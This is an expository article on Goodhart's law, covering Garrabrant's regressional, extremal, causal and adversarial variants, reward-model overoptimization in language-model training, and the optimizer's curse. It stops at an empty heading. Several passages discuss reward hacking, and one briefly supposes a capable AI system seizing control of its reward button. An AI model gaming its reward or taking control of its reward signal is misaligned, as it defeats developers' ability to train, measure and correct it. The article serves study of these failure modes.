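# The regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants of Goodhart's law

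## Proxies, selection and learned reward models

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to become less reliable once it is optimized for. If a school works only on raising its test scores, for example, the scores may no longer be a good measure of what the pupils know. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, and is now applied to education, medicine, management and machine learning. In 2017, AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant identified at least four different mechanisms that can produce the effect: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) developed these further. Developers of language models routinely encounter this problem because they train the models against a learned measure of quality.

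### What Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell wrote

Goodhart's remark comes from a paper on British monetary management. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper in 1976, in a volume from a July 1975 conference in Sydney, and lists it as the first reference to the law. Central banks had begun to use the quantity of money to guide policy because it had moved with incomes and prices in past data. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." His statement describes a policymaker relying on a correlation, and it doesn't require anyone to cheat. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the regularity may be genuine and still depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. A policy that relies on the regularity may change those institutions.

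The most quoted version of the law is shorter and much broader than Goodhart's. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), writing about the auditing of British universities, gave it the wording most people now use: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version drops both the statistics and Goodhart's cautious "tend to". Taken literally, it is too strong, since mildly optimizing a good measure can leave it nearly as informative as before.

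The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion independently, and probably earlier. Campbell (1976), *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, discusses the statistics governments use to judge their own programmes. He presented a version of the paper in 1974, and an evaluation journal reissued it as Campbell (2011). He wrote that the more "any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He called these two laws, and one of his examples illustrates both. In an experiment in Texarkana, outside contractors who taught struggling pupils were paid according to how much each pupil's test score rose, and they taught the answers to items on the final test. The scores then no longer measured what the pupils knew,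 and the teaching had also got worse.

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, writes that Campbell was looking at people who exploit a metric, while Goodhart was looking at an inference that breaks down when the rules change. In his second law, Campbell also claims that the thing being measured is damaged. Neither Goodhart's sentence nor Strathern's includes that claim, and a measure can become useless while the thing it measured is unaffected.

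### The goal, the proxy and the error

To keep the failure of a measure apart from damage to the goal, it helps to have a symbol for each. Let G, the goal, be the number that a designer would assign to an outcome if she could see everything she cares about. Let M, the proxy, be the number she can actually obtain and optimize. The error ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the difference between them, so that

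M = G + ξ.

A student whose real understanding merits 6 and whose test score is 9 has an error of 3. The equation holds for any proxy on the same scale as the goal, good or bad, so it has no empirical content until we add assumptions about how widely ξ varies, how rare its extreme values are, whether it depends on G, and whether it stays the same while someone pushes M up. Papers use different letters and sometimes the opposite sign. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI systems exploit faulty measures, uses a "proxy gap" of goal minus proxy, which is −ξ.

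### Selecting, intervening and announcing

The designer's use of the proxy determines what happens to the error. In an example from Manheim that fits all the cases, a teacher notices that students who ask more questions in class learn more. The number of questions is the proxy and learning is the goal.

Suppose the teacher counts questions for a term, tells nobody, and offers the five students with the highest counts a place in an advanced course. This is selection, because the teacher only picks among students, who ask and learn as much as before. The five are probably better learners than the average, though not by as much as their counts suggest, since some students ask a lot because they are talkative or confused. In the simplest formal version, which Manheim and Garrabrant use, the selector keeps every outcome whose proxy value M is at least some threshold c. The average value of the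 goal G among the outcomes kept is then E[G | M ≥ c].

Now suppose the teacher has every student ask a question in each lesson. This is an intervention, because it sets the proxy to a new value. The counts rise at once, but whether learning rises depends on why the two were correlated. If working out a question helps a student understand, some learning will follow. If interest in the subject produced both the questions and the learning, learning will not rise, because the teacher has not changed the students' interest. Statisticians use different notation for observing a proxy value and setting it. E[G | M = m] is the average value of the goal among outcomes that happen to have the proxy value m, and E[G | do(M = m)] is the average after someone has set the proxy to m. The two can differ greatly, and observational data will not always reveal the second.

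Or the teacher can announce that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions, which is the case Manheim describes. Students who want the grade then have a reason to ask questions even when they have none, and he expects many of these questions to get in the way of learning. The students are intervening on the proxy for their own ends. The teacher's old observations came from students who had no such reason, so they are a poor guide to what this class will do. The same problem can arise without an announcement. Once students find out how she filled the five places in the advanced course, those who want a place will also have a reason to ask more questions, so next year's counts will not mean what the earlier ones did.

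In Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, selection alone is enough to produce the regressional and extremal variants, while the causal variant requires an intervention and the adversarial variant requires a second agent.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A language model is a neural network that generates text one word or word fragment at a time, drawing each from probabilities it has learned. In reinforcement learning terms, it is a policy: a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions, which here are responses y to a prompt x. The base policy is the language model before the optimization in question begins.

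Nobody can write down G for "a good answer to whatever the user asks". Developers therefore collect comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It is usually a language model too, with an added output that gives a single number r(x, y) for a whole response. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

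P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions. The zero point of M is therefore arbitrary, and comparing M with G requires first putting them on one scale. For instance, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shift each reward model so that the base policy scores zero on average.

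The error here has at least two sources. People's quick choices are an imperfect guide to what they would want on reflection, and the network has to generalize from a limited number of those choices. Wang and colleagues add that training reduces many context-dependent values to one number, and that features such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting can score highly because they reliably won approval in the comparisons. Some developers replace the people with an AI judge or an automatic check, such as a set of tests that code must pass. According to the survey, these substitutes introduce different errors, because the AI judge's blind spots carry over to the model and a check on the final answer doesn't cover how the model arrived at it.

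### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the base policy, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. This is selection in the strict sense, because the scores don't affect which n responses the base policy produces.

Researchers usually measure how hard best-of-n optimizes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the optimized policy π has moved from the base policy π₀. The divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π, where the ratio is the factor by which optimization has changed the probability of y. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and its unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural.

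For best-of-n the value follows from a short calculation. Give each response a rank u, the share of the base policy's draws that score below it. Under the base policy, u takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often. For a response of rank u to win among n draws, the other n − 1 must all fall below it, which has probability u^(n−1), and any of the n draws could be the winner. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of such a response by n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives

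KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation assumes that no two responses tie. With n = 100, the formula gives 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats, the same distance as for a policy restricted to a fixed thirty-seventh of the base policy's output. The distance grows slowly because of the logarithm. It is 5.9 nats for 1,000 draws and about 10 for the 60,000 draws that Gao and colleagues tried in their largest run. The formula doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model, so a random scorer would move the policy just as far without improving its responses.

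Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Then the cycle repeats. After many rounds the model can produce text that the base policy would practically never have come up with in any feasible number of draws. To hold it back, developers commonly subtract a KL penalty from the score. In the standard objective, as Wang and colleagues give it, training looks for the policy that maximizes

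E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β is the price of each nat in units of proxy score. If training could find the exact maximum, it would multiply the base probability of every response by e^(r/β) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Take a response that the base policy gives a million times less often than some rival. To draw level with the rival it needs a proxy score about 13.8β higher. A large β thus keeps such oddities out unless their scores are enormous, and a small β lets them in cheaply.

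KL divergence is useful for following one method as it optimizes harder, but it is a poor way to compare two different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve responses and to make them worse. A policy can reach a large KL through changes unrelated to the reward, while a small but well-targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

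### Overoptimization

Gao and colleagues tracked the average proxy score and the average goal, both set to zero at the base policy, as optimization increased KL from that policy. They used a larger reward model in place of human judges so that they could measure the "goal" at every point. With both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the two averages rise together at first, because much of what the reward model has learned to favour is good. The goal rises more slowly, then peaks and falls while the proxy score keeps rising. The stretch beyond the peak is called overoptimization. Up to the peak, making the measure a target improved the goal, which is a problem for a literal reading of Strathern's sentence.

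Some researchers focus on a gap between the proxy and the true reward, others on a fall in the true reward. Manheim and Garrabrant speak of a Goodhart effect when optimization makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse, which can happen while the goal is still improving. Other researchers, whose definition Wang and colleagues report, reserve the term "reward hacking" for cases where optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward. A policy that has improved less than its proxy score suggests is still better than the base policy, but one optimized past the peak in true reward is getting worse and may end up worse than the base policy.

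The proxy score rises both before and after the goal peaks, so a developer who watches only that score cannot tell when the peak has passed. Finding the peak requires measuring the goal independently, for example by collecting fresh human judgements of the optimized policy's current responses. The KL penalty did not remove this difficulty in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs. Performance on the goal depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and at a given distance it was no higher with the penalty than without. The penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, much as ending the training sooner would have done. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be especially sensitive to the training algorithm's settings, and their experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation.

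## The four variants as first stated

The division into four variants dates from a blog post of 30 December 2017 by Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, argued that Goodhart's sentence covers "(at least) four different mechanisms" by which a proxy breaks when someone optimizes it. He gave each one a definition, a simple model and a suggested remedy. His regressional variant includes effects that already had names, such as regression to the mean and the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction has probably overestimated the prize. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a closely related effect, in which even a neutral optimizer seeks out the cases where the proxy overstates the goal.

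David Manheim commented on Garrabrant's post that Goodhart may have intended only the adversarial variant, and suggested that they write a more formal version together. In the post, Garrabrant also calls the adversarial variant the main mechanism behind the original law. This is disputable, because Goodhart's central bank could run into the causal variant without any adversary. Manheim and Garrabrant put the first version of their paper online in March 2018 and the last revision in February 2019.

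### The regulator and its threshold

Manheim and Garrabrant call the optimizer a regulator and the proxy a metric. The regulator controls a system that can be in many states, and permits only those whose metric exceeds a threshold c. Raising c means optimizing harder. Almost every state qualifies when c is low, so the metric hardly affects the outcome, but a very high c leaves only a few states, which are likely to be unusual in other ways too.

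Garrabrant's post and the comments under it illustrate all four variants with basketball, where the goal is playing ability and the proxy is height. The regulator could be a scout who considers only players taller than c.

### Height as a proxy for basketball ability

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for a high error, so the goal predictably falls short of what the proxy suggests. A scout who selects basketball players by height will do better than one who picks people at random, but the best players are not the tallest. A reader posting as Unnamed, who contributed this example, pointed out that the reigning Most Valuable Player of the American professional league, the NBA, was only 6 ft 3 in (1.91 m). A random seven-footer in his twenties would probably be pretty good, but not good enough for the NBA. Height and ability have no common scale, so Garrabrant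 uses percentiles to define "falling short". A typical member of the tallest 1% is a worse player than a typical member of the best 1%.

In extremal Goodhart, outcomes with an extreme proxy value differ so much from ordinary outcomes that the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, grew to 8 ft 11 in (2.72 m) because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. A scout who extended the trend from ordinary players would have expected Wadlow to be the best basketball player in history. The regressional effect alone would have made him somewhat worse than that, but in reality he would have struggled to play at all. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to the difference between interpolating within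 the data and extrapolating beyond it. They consider the extremal variant harder to anticipate, because a proxy can seem to work under weak optimization and then fail abruptly under strong optimization.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so intervening to raise the proxy may not raise the goal. The post's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball. This reverses the earlier roles, making height the goal and basketball skill the proxy. Another reader suggested an example that keeps height as the proxy, in which a college team in the early 1900s gives all its players high-heeled shoes because taller people are better at basketball. The players become slower and injure their feet.

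The shoe story doesn't quite fit Garrabrant's definition, because height does cause ability. Heels, however, add height without adding whatever makes tall players good, such as reach. The 2018 paper's broader definition handles this better. According to Manheim's (2018) summary in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, the causal path between proxy and goal is indirect, and intervening can change the relationship between them. The broader definition also covers interventions that make things worse, as the shoes do, as well as ones that achieve nothing.

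In adversarial Goodhart, optimizing a proxy gives agents with other goals a reason to make high proxy values coincide with what they want, which destroys the proxy's correlation with the designer's goal. For example, basketball players who hope for a professional contract may lie about their height. A hypothetical college player might grow his hair up so that teams will measure to the top of it. In a real case, a Stanford graduate named Collins told The New York Times in 2003 that in his junior year he had told the university's sports publicist he wanted to be 7 feet tall, and that he had been listed at 7 feet ever since.

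### What has to be present for each variant

The scout can run into the regressional and extremal variants by measuring people and choosing among them, even if nobody's height changes and nobody knows he is measuring. Garrabrant distinguishes the two variants using a proxy and a goal that follow a joint normal distribution, a bell curve in two dimensions. The regressional effect occurs in this case because the correlation is imperfect, but the extremal effect does not, because the relationship between proxy and goal stays the same at extreme values.

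The causal variant appears only when the scout changes the players' heights. Garrabrant counts a failure as causal if it disappears when the regulator picks states that have a high proxy value instead of bringing them about. A scout who measures players barefoot and picks the tallest may still get a clumsy team, but shoes won't be the cause.

The adversarial variant requires a second agent with its own goal, which Garrabrant writes as W. The agent and the designer draw on the same resources, so more of W tends to mean less of G. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search through a large and rich enough space of options is bound to include some that act as adversaries, so an AI system that searches for good plans or programs could produce its own adversary. An adversary can also exploit the extremal variant, because the few cases with extreme proxy values are easier to manipulate than all of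 them.

Sources list the variants in different orders. The post puts causal before extremal, while MIRI's *New paper*, the 2018 announcement of the paper, puts extremal before causal, which keeps the two variants that need only selection together. Demski and Garrabrant also discuss extremal before causal, but they add that the variants begin to appear in a different order as optimization power increases: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. They offer this order as a rough guide, without proof. The basketball example is an exception, because a player can lie about his height to a scout who is barely selecting.

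| Variant | What it requires | Simple model | Remedy suggested in the 2017 post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection | M = G + ξ, where ξ is noise. A high M tends to come with a high ξ. | Still choose the highest proxy value, but find a proxy more tightly correlated with the goal. To estimate the result accurately, use a second proxy with an independent error. |
| Extremal | Selection strong enough to reach unfamiliar cases | M goes with G over the ordinary range but not beyond it. | Choose a high proxy value, but not one so high that it leads to a very different domain. |
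| Causal | An intervention on the proxy | G causes M, or a third factor causes both. The intervention raises M by a route that bypasses G. | Select instead of intervening, or first check that the proxy causes the goal. |
| Adversarial | A second agent that knows about the proxy | The agent, whose goal is W, makes a high M coincide with a high W instead of a high G. | Keep the proxy secret, or choose a very simple proxy and optimize it very hard. |

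Garrabrant names two existing techniques for the extremal variant. Quantilization means choosing at random from, say, the top 1% of a trusted set of options instead of taking the best one. Regularization means adding a penalty that discourages extreme solutions, as the KL penalty does in language-model training.

His advice on the causal variant is less reliable than it sounds. Checking that the proxy causes the goal would not have stopped the team from buying the shoes, because height does cause ability. Manheim argues more generally that working out causal structure is very hard even with randomized trials, unless one tests every combination of the relevant factors, and that greater machine intelligence will not remove the difficulty.

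Garrabrant has little confidence in his remedies for the adversarial variant. He expects secrecy to work against ordinary adversaries but not against superintelligent ones. His other remedy is to choose a simple proxy and optimize it so hard that an adversary has no room to add anything, which he writes "is not a good plan" but is all he has. If the target is to reach Mars as fast as possible, a plan with a hidden purpose will probably be slower than one without, and so will not be chosen. But the fastest plan would probably also involve accelerations that no passenger could survive, which is an extremal failure. Optimizing harder therefore conflicts with his remedy for the extremal variant, which is to limit optimization.

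### The subcategories in the 2018 paper

Manheim and Garrabrant split the extremal variant in two. In *model insufficiency*, the regulator uses a simplified model of how the metric relates to the goal. The model works well enough in the ordinary range but omits factors that become dominant once optimization moves the system outside it. In a *change in regime*, the system starts to follow different rules past some point, and the regulator has never observed it there. Wadlow could illustrate either. If the strain that height puts on a body grows steadily but is too small to notice in ordinary players, the scout's model was insufficient. If the important difference is that his height came from a disorder rather than ordinary growth, he belongs to a different regime.

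The three causal subcategories differ in how the metric and the goal are connected. With a *shared cause*, a third factor produces both, as the students' interest may have done in the teacher's class. With an *intermediary*, the connection runs through another variable, and the regulator disrupts it by acting on that variable. In *metric manipulation*, the regulator changes the metric directly without changing what it was supposed to reflect. The example of the high-heeled shoes is closest to this case.

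The adversarial subcategories differ in whether the regulator has given the other agent an incentive. In *adversarial misalignment* it has not. The agent already has a goal, knows which metric the regulator will select on, and acts first. Suppose a players' agent knows that a club will sign the tallest man on any list he sends. He can fill the list with clients he wants to be rid of and make sure the tallest is the one he most wants to place. The paper uses the name *Campbell's law* for a version in which the agent selects by his own metric, such as his commission, after making it correlate with the regulator's metric. This is narrower than what Campbell wrote about social indicators.

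In the *cobra effects*, the regulator creates the incentive. The name refers to a story about colonial India, in which officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and people started breeding cobras to collect it. Suppose the club pays its scouts a bonus for every inch of height they bring in. If a scout buys the players thick insoles, he changes what a measured inch stands for. This is the *normal cobra effect*, in which the agent intervenes. Another scout might search the world for the tallest men alive. He changes nothing about them, but he will come back with people like Wadlow. This is the *non-causal cobra effect*, in which the agent only selects, but makes the regressional or extremal failure worse by selecting harder than the regulator would have.

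### What the authors left open

Neither Garrabrant nor Manheim claimed that the list was complete. Demski and Garrabrant repeat the "at least" and describe a problem that may be a separate variant. If programmers reward an AI system by pressing a button, a capable system may try to take control of the button instead of doing what the programmers want. One could call the problem extremal, because such plans are outliers with very high scores, or causal, because the intervention breaks the link between the reward and the desired behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant leave undecided whether it is one of the four, "or a fifth, or something all its own".

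The adversarial class was the least settled. The 2018 paper mentions "clearly further dynamics worth exploring", and by September of that year Manheim was proposing a replacement. Manheim (2018), in *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, calls the paper's adversarial list "still incomplete" and too focused on one agent facing one regulator. He offers five failures instead, and develops them a month later in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018):

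- accidental steering, in which agents jointly push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate;
- coordination failure, in which agents with compatible goals get in each other's way;
- adversarial misalignment, in which an opponent exploits the gaps in a victim's model;
- input spoofing and filtering, in which an opponent feeds the victim false or selected data;
- goal co-option, in which an opponent tampers with the victim's goal itself.

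Accidental steering and coordination failure can occur without hostility. In Manheim's model of accidental steering, the metric is positively correlated with the goal up to a value a and negatively correlated with it beyond that. Each agent raises the metric by less than a, which would be harmless if that agent acted alone, but together they raise it by more than a.

Manheim wrote in September that he meant the five to be exhaustive and not to overlap, but wasn't sure he had achieved either. The October paper calls the list "conceptually complete", but allows that failures involving more than two parties might need further classes. In December 2019, Manheim replied to *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an essay that had called the adversarial category too broad. He wrote that the paper with Garrabrant had been clear that this variant "was less clear than the other modes and needed further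 work", and that his own attempt had cleared up less of the confusion than he had hoped. But he stood by one conclusion from that attempt, that every multi-agent failure is really one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or a lack of coordination.

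## Regressional Goodhart: selecting on noise

In the simplest model of the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus random noise. If the goal and the noise both follow normal distributions, we can calculate how far the goal will fall short of the proxy. We can also show that selecting harder on the proxy never lowers the goal on average, which has led at least one critic to doubt that this variant is a form of Goodhart's law.

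### The shrinkage formula

Suppose that G and ξ are independent, that both follow normal distributions, and that both average zero. The proxy is M = G + ξ. Write Var for the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and let

λ = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

This is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the goal. Now subtract λM from G and call the remainder R. The covariance of R with M, which measures how far the two rise and fall together, is Var(G) − λ(Var(G) + Var(ξ)), and this equals zero. For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance means independence, so R averages zero whatever the value of M. It follows that

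E[G | M = m] = λm.

A designer who sees a score of m should therefore expect a goal value of only λm. If the error varies as much as the goal, λ is one half. If the error's standard deviation is a third of the goal's, λ is 0.9. For low scores, the formula gives an estimate above the score, because an outcome with a very low score has probably had some bad luck.

Gao and colleagues prove a version that allows averages other than zero:

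E[G | M = m] = E[G] + λ(m − E[G] − E[ξ]) + ε.

They assume that the goal and the error are independent and that the goal is normally distributed. If the error is also normally distributed, the extra term ε is zero. They also allow any other continuous error distribution that stays within δ of its mean, in which case ε becomes negligible compared with Var(ξ) as δ shrinks. With a bounded error, though, the formula is an approximation for a fixed score and cannot hold at extreme scores. An error with mean zero that never exceeds δ can't put the goal more than δ below the proxy, but the shortfall in the formula, (1 − λ)m, grows without limit as m increases.

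Since λ is positive, the average goal rises whenever the proxy does. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the goal peaked and then fell, so they concluded that normally distributed noise could not be the whole explanation. Either the error had some other distribution, such as one with heavy tails, or another variant was involved.

### Best of 100

An example is best-of-n sampling with n = 100, where the goal and the error each have a variance of 1. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The proxy has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41 and the winner's average score is 3.55. Half of that is error, so the winner's goal value averages only 1.77. If the designer could select on the goal directly, she would get an average of 2.51.

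So the winner is half as good as its score suggests, but it still achieves 71% of the available improvement. In the normal model, this share always equals the correlation between G and M, regardless of the number of responses.

With 1,000 draws the winner averages 4.58 on the proxy and 2.29 on the goal, and with 10,000 draws it averages 5.45 and 2.72. Both averages grow almost in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. From 10 draws to 10,000, the goal gains 0.92 to 0.95 per unit of √KL, and the proxy gains twice that. Gao and colleagues fitted the goal in their best-of-n runs with the curve d(α − βd), where d is √KL and α and β are constants. Their proxy scores rose roughly linearly with d. They suggest interpreting the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. In this example, the proxy's slope would be about 1.9,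 α would be about 0.9, and β, which bends the curve downwards, would be zero.

These are averages, and a single pick can still get worse with more draws. Gao and colleagues list the winning responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as the number of draws increases. With 10 draws, the winner was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a goal score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it was a sentence about tornadoes full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a goal score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it was a description of a pothole, whose goal score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. The goal scores came from a larger reward model and don't seem to be a reliable measure of how well a response answers the riddle.

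### Errors that depend on the goal

Real errors may depend on the goal. A grader who avoids extreme marks will score excellent answers too low and terrible ones too high, so his error tends to be negative when the goal is high. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence while keeping the goal and the error jointly normal. Write a for the variance of G, b for the variance of ξ, and c for their covariance. The covariance of G with M is then a + c, and the variance of M is a + b + 2c. The same argument as before gives

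E[G | M = m] = m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Majka and El-Mhamdi's own result is that, as a threshold m rises, the average value of the goal among all outcomes above m approaches this same multiple of m.

They state the result for a goal that varies more than the error, a > b, but this condition is stricter than necessary. The slope is positive whenever a + c is positive, which means the proxy and the goal are positively correlated. The slope can be negative if the error varies more than the goal and has a strong negative correlation with it. For example, the slope is −0.25 when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, but that proxy was negatively correlated with the goal before any optimization. If the proxy and the goal are jointly normal and positively correlated, selecting harder on the proxy never makes the goal worse on average.

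The effect of the covariance depends on what one holds fixed. The table gives best-of-100 results for a goal with variance 4 and an error with variance 1. Selecting on the goal itself would yield 5.02.

| Covariance c | Slope | Winner's average proxy | Winner's average goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 | 4.34 | 4.34 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 5.61 | 4.49 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 6.63 | 4.74 |

Majka and El-Mhamdi list positive covariance as bad for the expected goal, which is true in their setting, where one compares outcomes with the same score. The table shows the opposite for a fixed number of draws. An error that favours good responses makes the scores more misleading, but it also makes those responses more likely to be selected.

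Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided" with any inexact metric. The row with c = −1 is a counterexample to one reading of this claim, because the winner's goal there is, on average, exactly equal to its score. This happens whenever c = −b, and a designer can arrange it by multiplying an ordinary noisy score by λ. The loss of quality is still unavoidable, since 4.34 is less than 5.02.

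### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this shortfall the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that when an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate, that option will, on average, turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Demski and Garrabrant treat the optimizer's curse and regressional Goodhart as the same thing.

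In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst is disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 options the disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in the blog post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. Picking the highest estimate does no harm here, because all the options are equally good. The true values have no variance, so λ is zero and the winning estimate is entirely error.

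The option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. An estimate is unbiased if, for an option with a given true value, the errors would average out over many repeated estimates. The analyst, however, knows the estimate and wants the true value, and she is looking at the highest estimate, which was probably raised by a favourable error.

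The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the original figures, which came from a faulty simulation. If the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and should expect a disappointment of 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported. At two standard deviations apart, she picks correctly 92% of the time, but her estimate is still too high by 0.21 on average.

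### "Just use Bayes"

Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as evidence about the true value. The analyst specifies a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values before she sees any estimates, and how accurate the estimates are. She then uses Bayes' rule to revise the distribution for each option in light of the estimates, and chooses the option with the highest revised average. For a normal goal and a normal error that both average zero, the revised average is λm. In the best-of-100 example, the designer would then forecast 1.77 instead of 3.55 and would be right on average.

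She would also choose the same response as before, because multiplying every score by the same λ does not change which score is highest. The choice can change if some scores are noisier than others, since noisier scores shrink more, or if she expected some responses to be better than others before seeing the scores.

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each of their labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest label is 60. A buyer who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

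How much Bayes' rule would help him depends on his prior. The dice give the noisy labels an error variance of 66.5. Suppose he believed beforehand that boxes hold 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The formula shrinks the label of 60 to an estimate of 49.1, so he correctly takes the exact box. With a prior standard deviation of 6, the estimate would be 50.3, so he would still pick the wrong box.

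When options are scored with equally noisy proxies, ranking them by score matches ranking them by expected goal value only if the error distribution has a suitable shape, such as the normal distribution. Demski and Garrabrant describe a goal with a variance of 1 and a proxy that is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with even odds. If one option scores 10.5, its goal value is almost certainly 0.5, because the alternative, 20.5, is far outside the goal's usual range. By the same reasoning, an option that scores −8 almost certainly has a goal value of 2. A Bayesian would therefore correctly choose the option that scored −8, even though both scores are equally noisy.

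Demski and Garrabrant argue that Bayesian calculations are often intractable and that their answers deserve trust only if the prior reflects the world well enough. A common way to obtain a prior is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the average and spread of the true values from the options themselves. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used this approach, and so did the blogger's overlapping paper a year later. But the analyst usually has to get the error variance from elsewhere.

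Suppose a designer's scores have a variance of 4, and she believes error accounts for 1 of this. She will shrink scores by multiplying them by 0.75, so if the best of 100 responses scores 5.02, she will expect its goal value to be 3.76. If error actually accounts for 3 of the 4, the winner's goal value will average 1.25. She cannot detect her mistake from the scores, because both cases produce the same distribution of M. She would need independent information about G, such as careful human judgements of a sample of responses.

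### Is this Goodhart's law?

The essay *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law, because selecting on the measure doesn't make it worse. If taller people are better at basketball on average, even at extreme heights, then height is the same decent but imperfect measure among the tallest people as it was before a scout selected on it. The variant then shows only that one cannot perfectly optimize what one cannot perfectly measure, which the essay treats as obvious.

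Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. Whether it does so in the normal model depends on how one measures it. The slope stays the same. If the goal and the error have equal variances, each extra point of proxy goes with an average of half a point more of the goal, both among ordinary outcomes and among the top 1%. But the correlation within the selected group falls, from 0.71 over all outcomes to 0.38 among the top 10% by proxy score, 0.30 among the top 1% and 0.22 among the top 0.01%. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that it goes to zero as the threshold rises, whatever the covariance between the goal and the error, unless the two are perfectly correlated.

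The essay acknowledges that selection usually lowers a correlation, an effect statisticians call range restriction, but doubts that Garrabrant meant this. A good reason not to count the effect as a collapse is that the top 1% have similar proxy scores, while their goal values scatter around the line as widely as anyone else's. Any narrow band of scores would show the same effect, including one in the middle that nobody would want to select. The correlation falls because the range of scores is narrow, and optimization matters only because it produces a narrow range.

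A proxy that helps a designer find the finalists may barely help in choosing between them. If two finalists score 3.5 and 3.6, the expected goal value of the second is only 0.05 higher, while the goal value of each is uncertain by about 0.7 in either direction. The designer would do better to get a second opinion than to choose by score.

Researchers who study the mathematics have mostly responded by grading how strong the effect is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, conclude that a normal error produces "only a very weak Goodhart's law". Majka and El-Mhamdi call the case "benign", because the correlation vanishes while the goal keeps growing. By the essay's own standard, the regressional variant would count if highly correlated measures did worse under selection than people naively expect. The normal model gives this little support,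 since a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 captures 90% of the available improvement. The objection is therefore largely right about the measure, but the designer's forecast will be wrong if she takes the winning score at face value.

### Where a reward model's noise comes from

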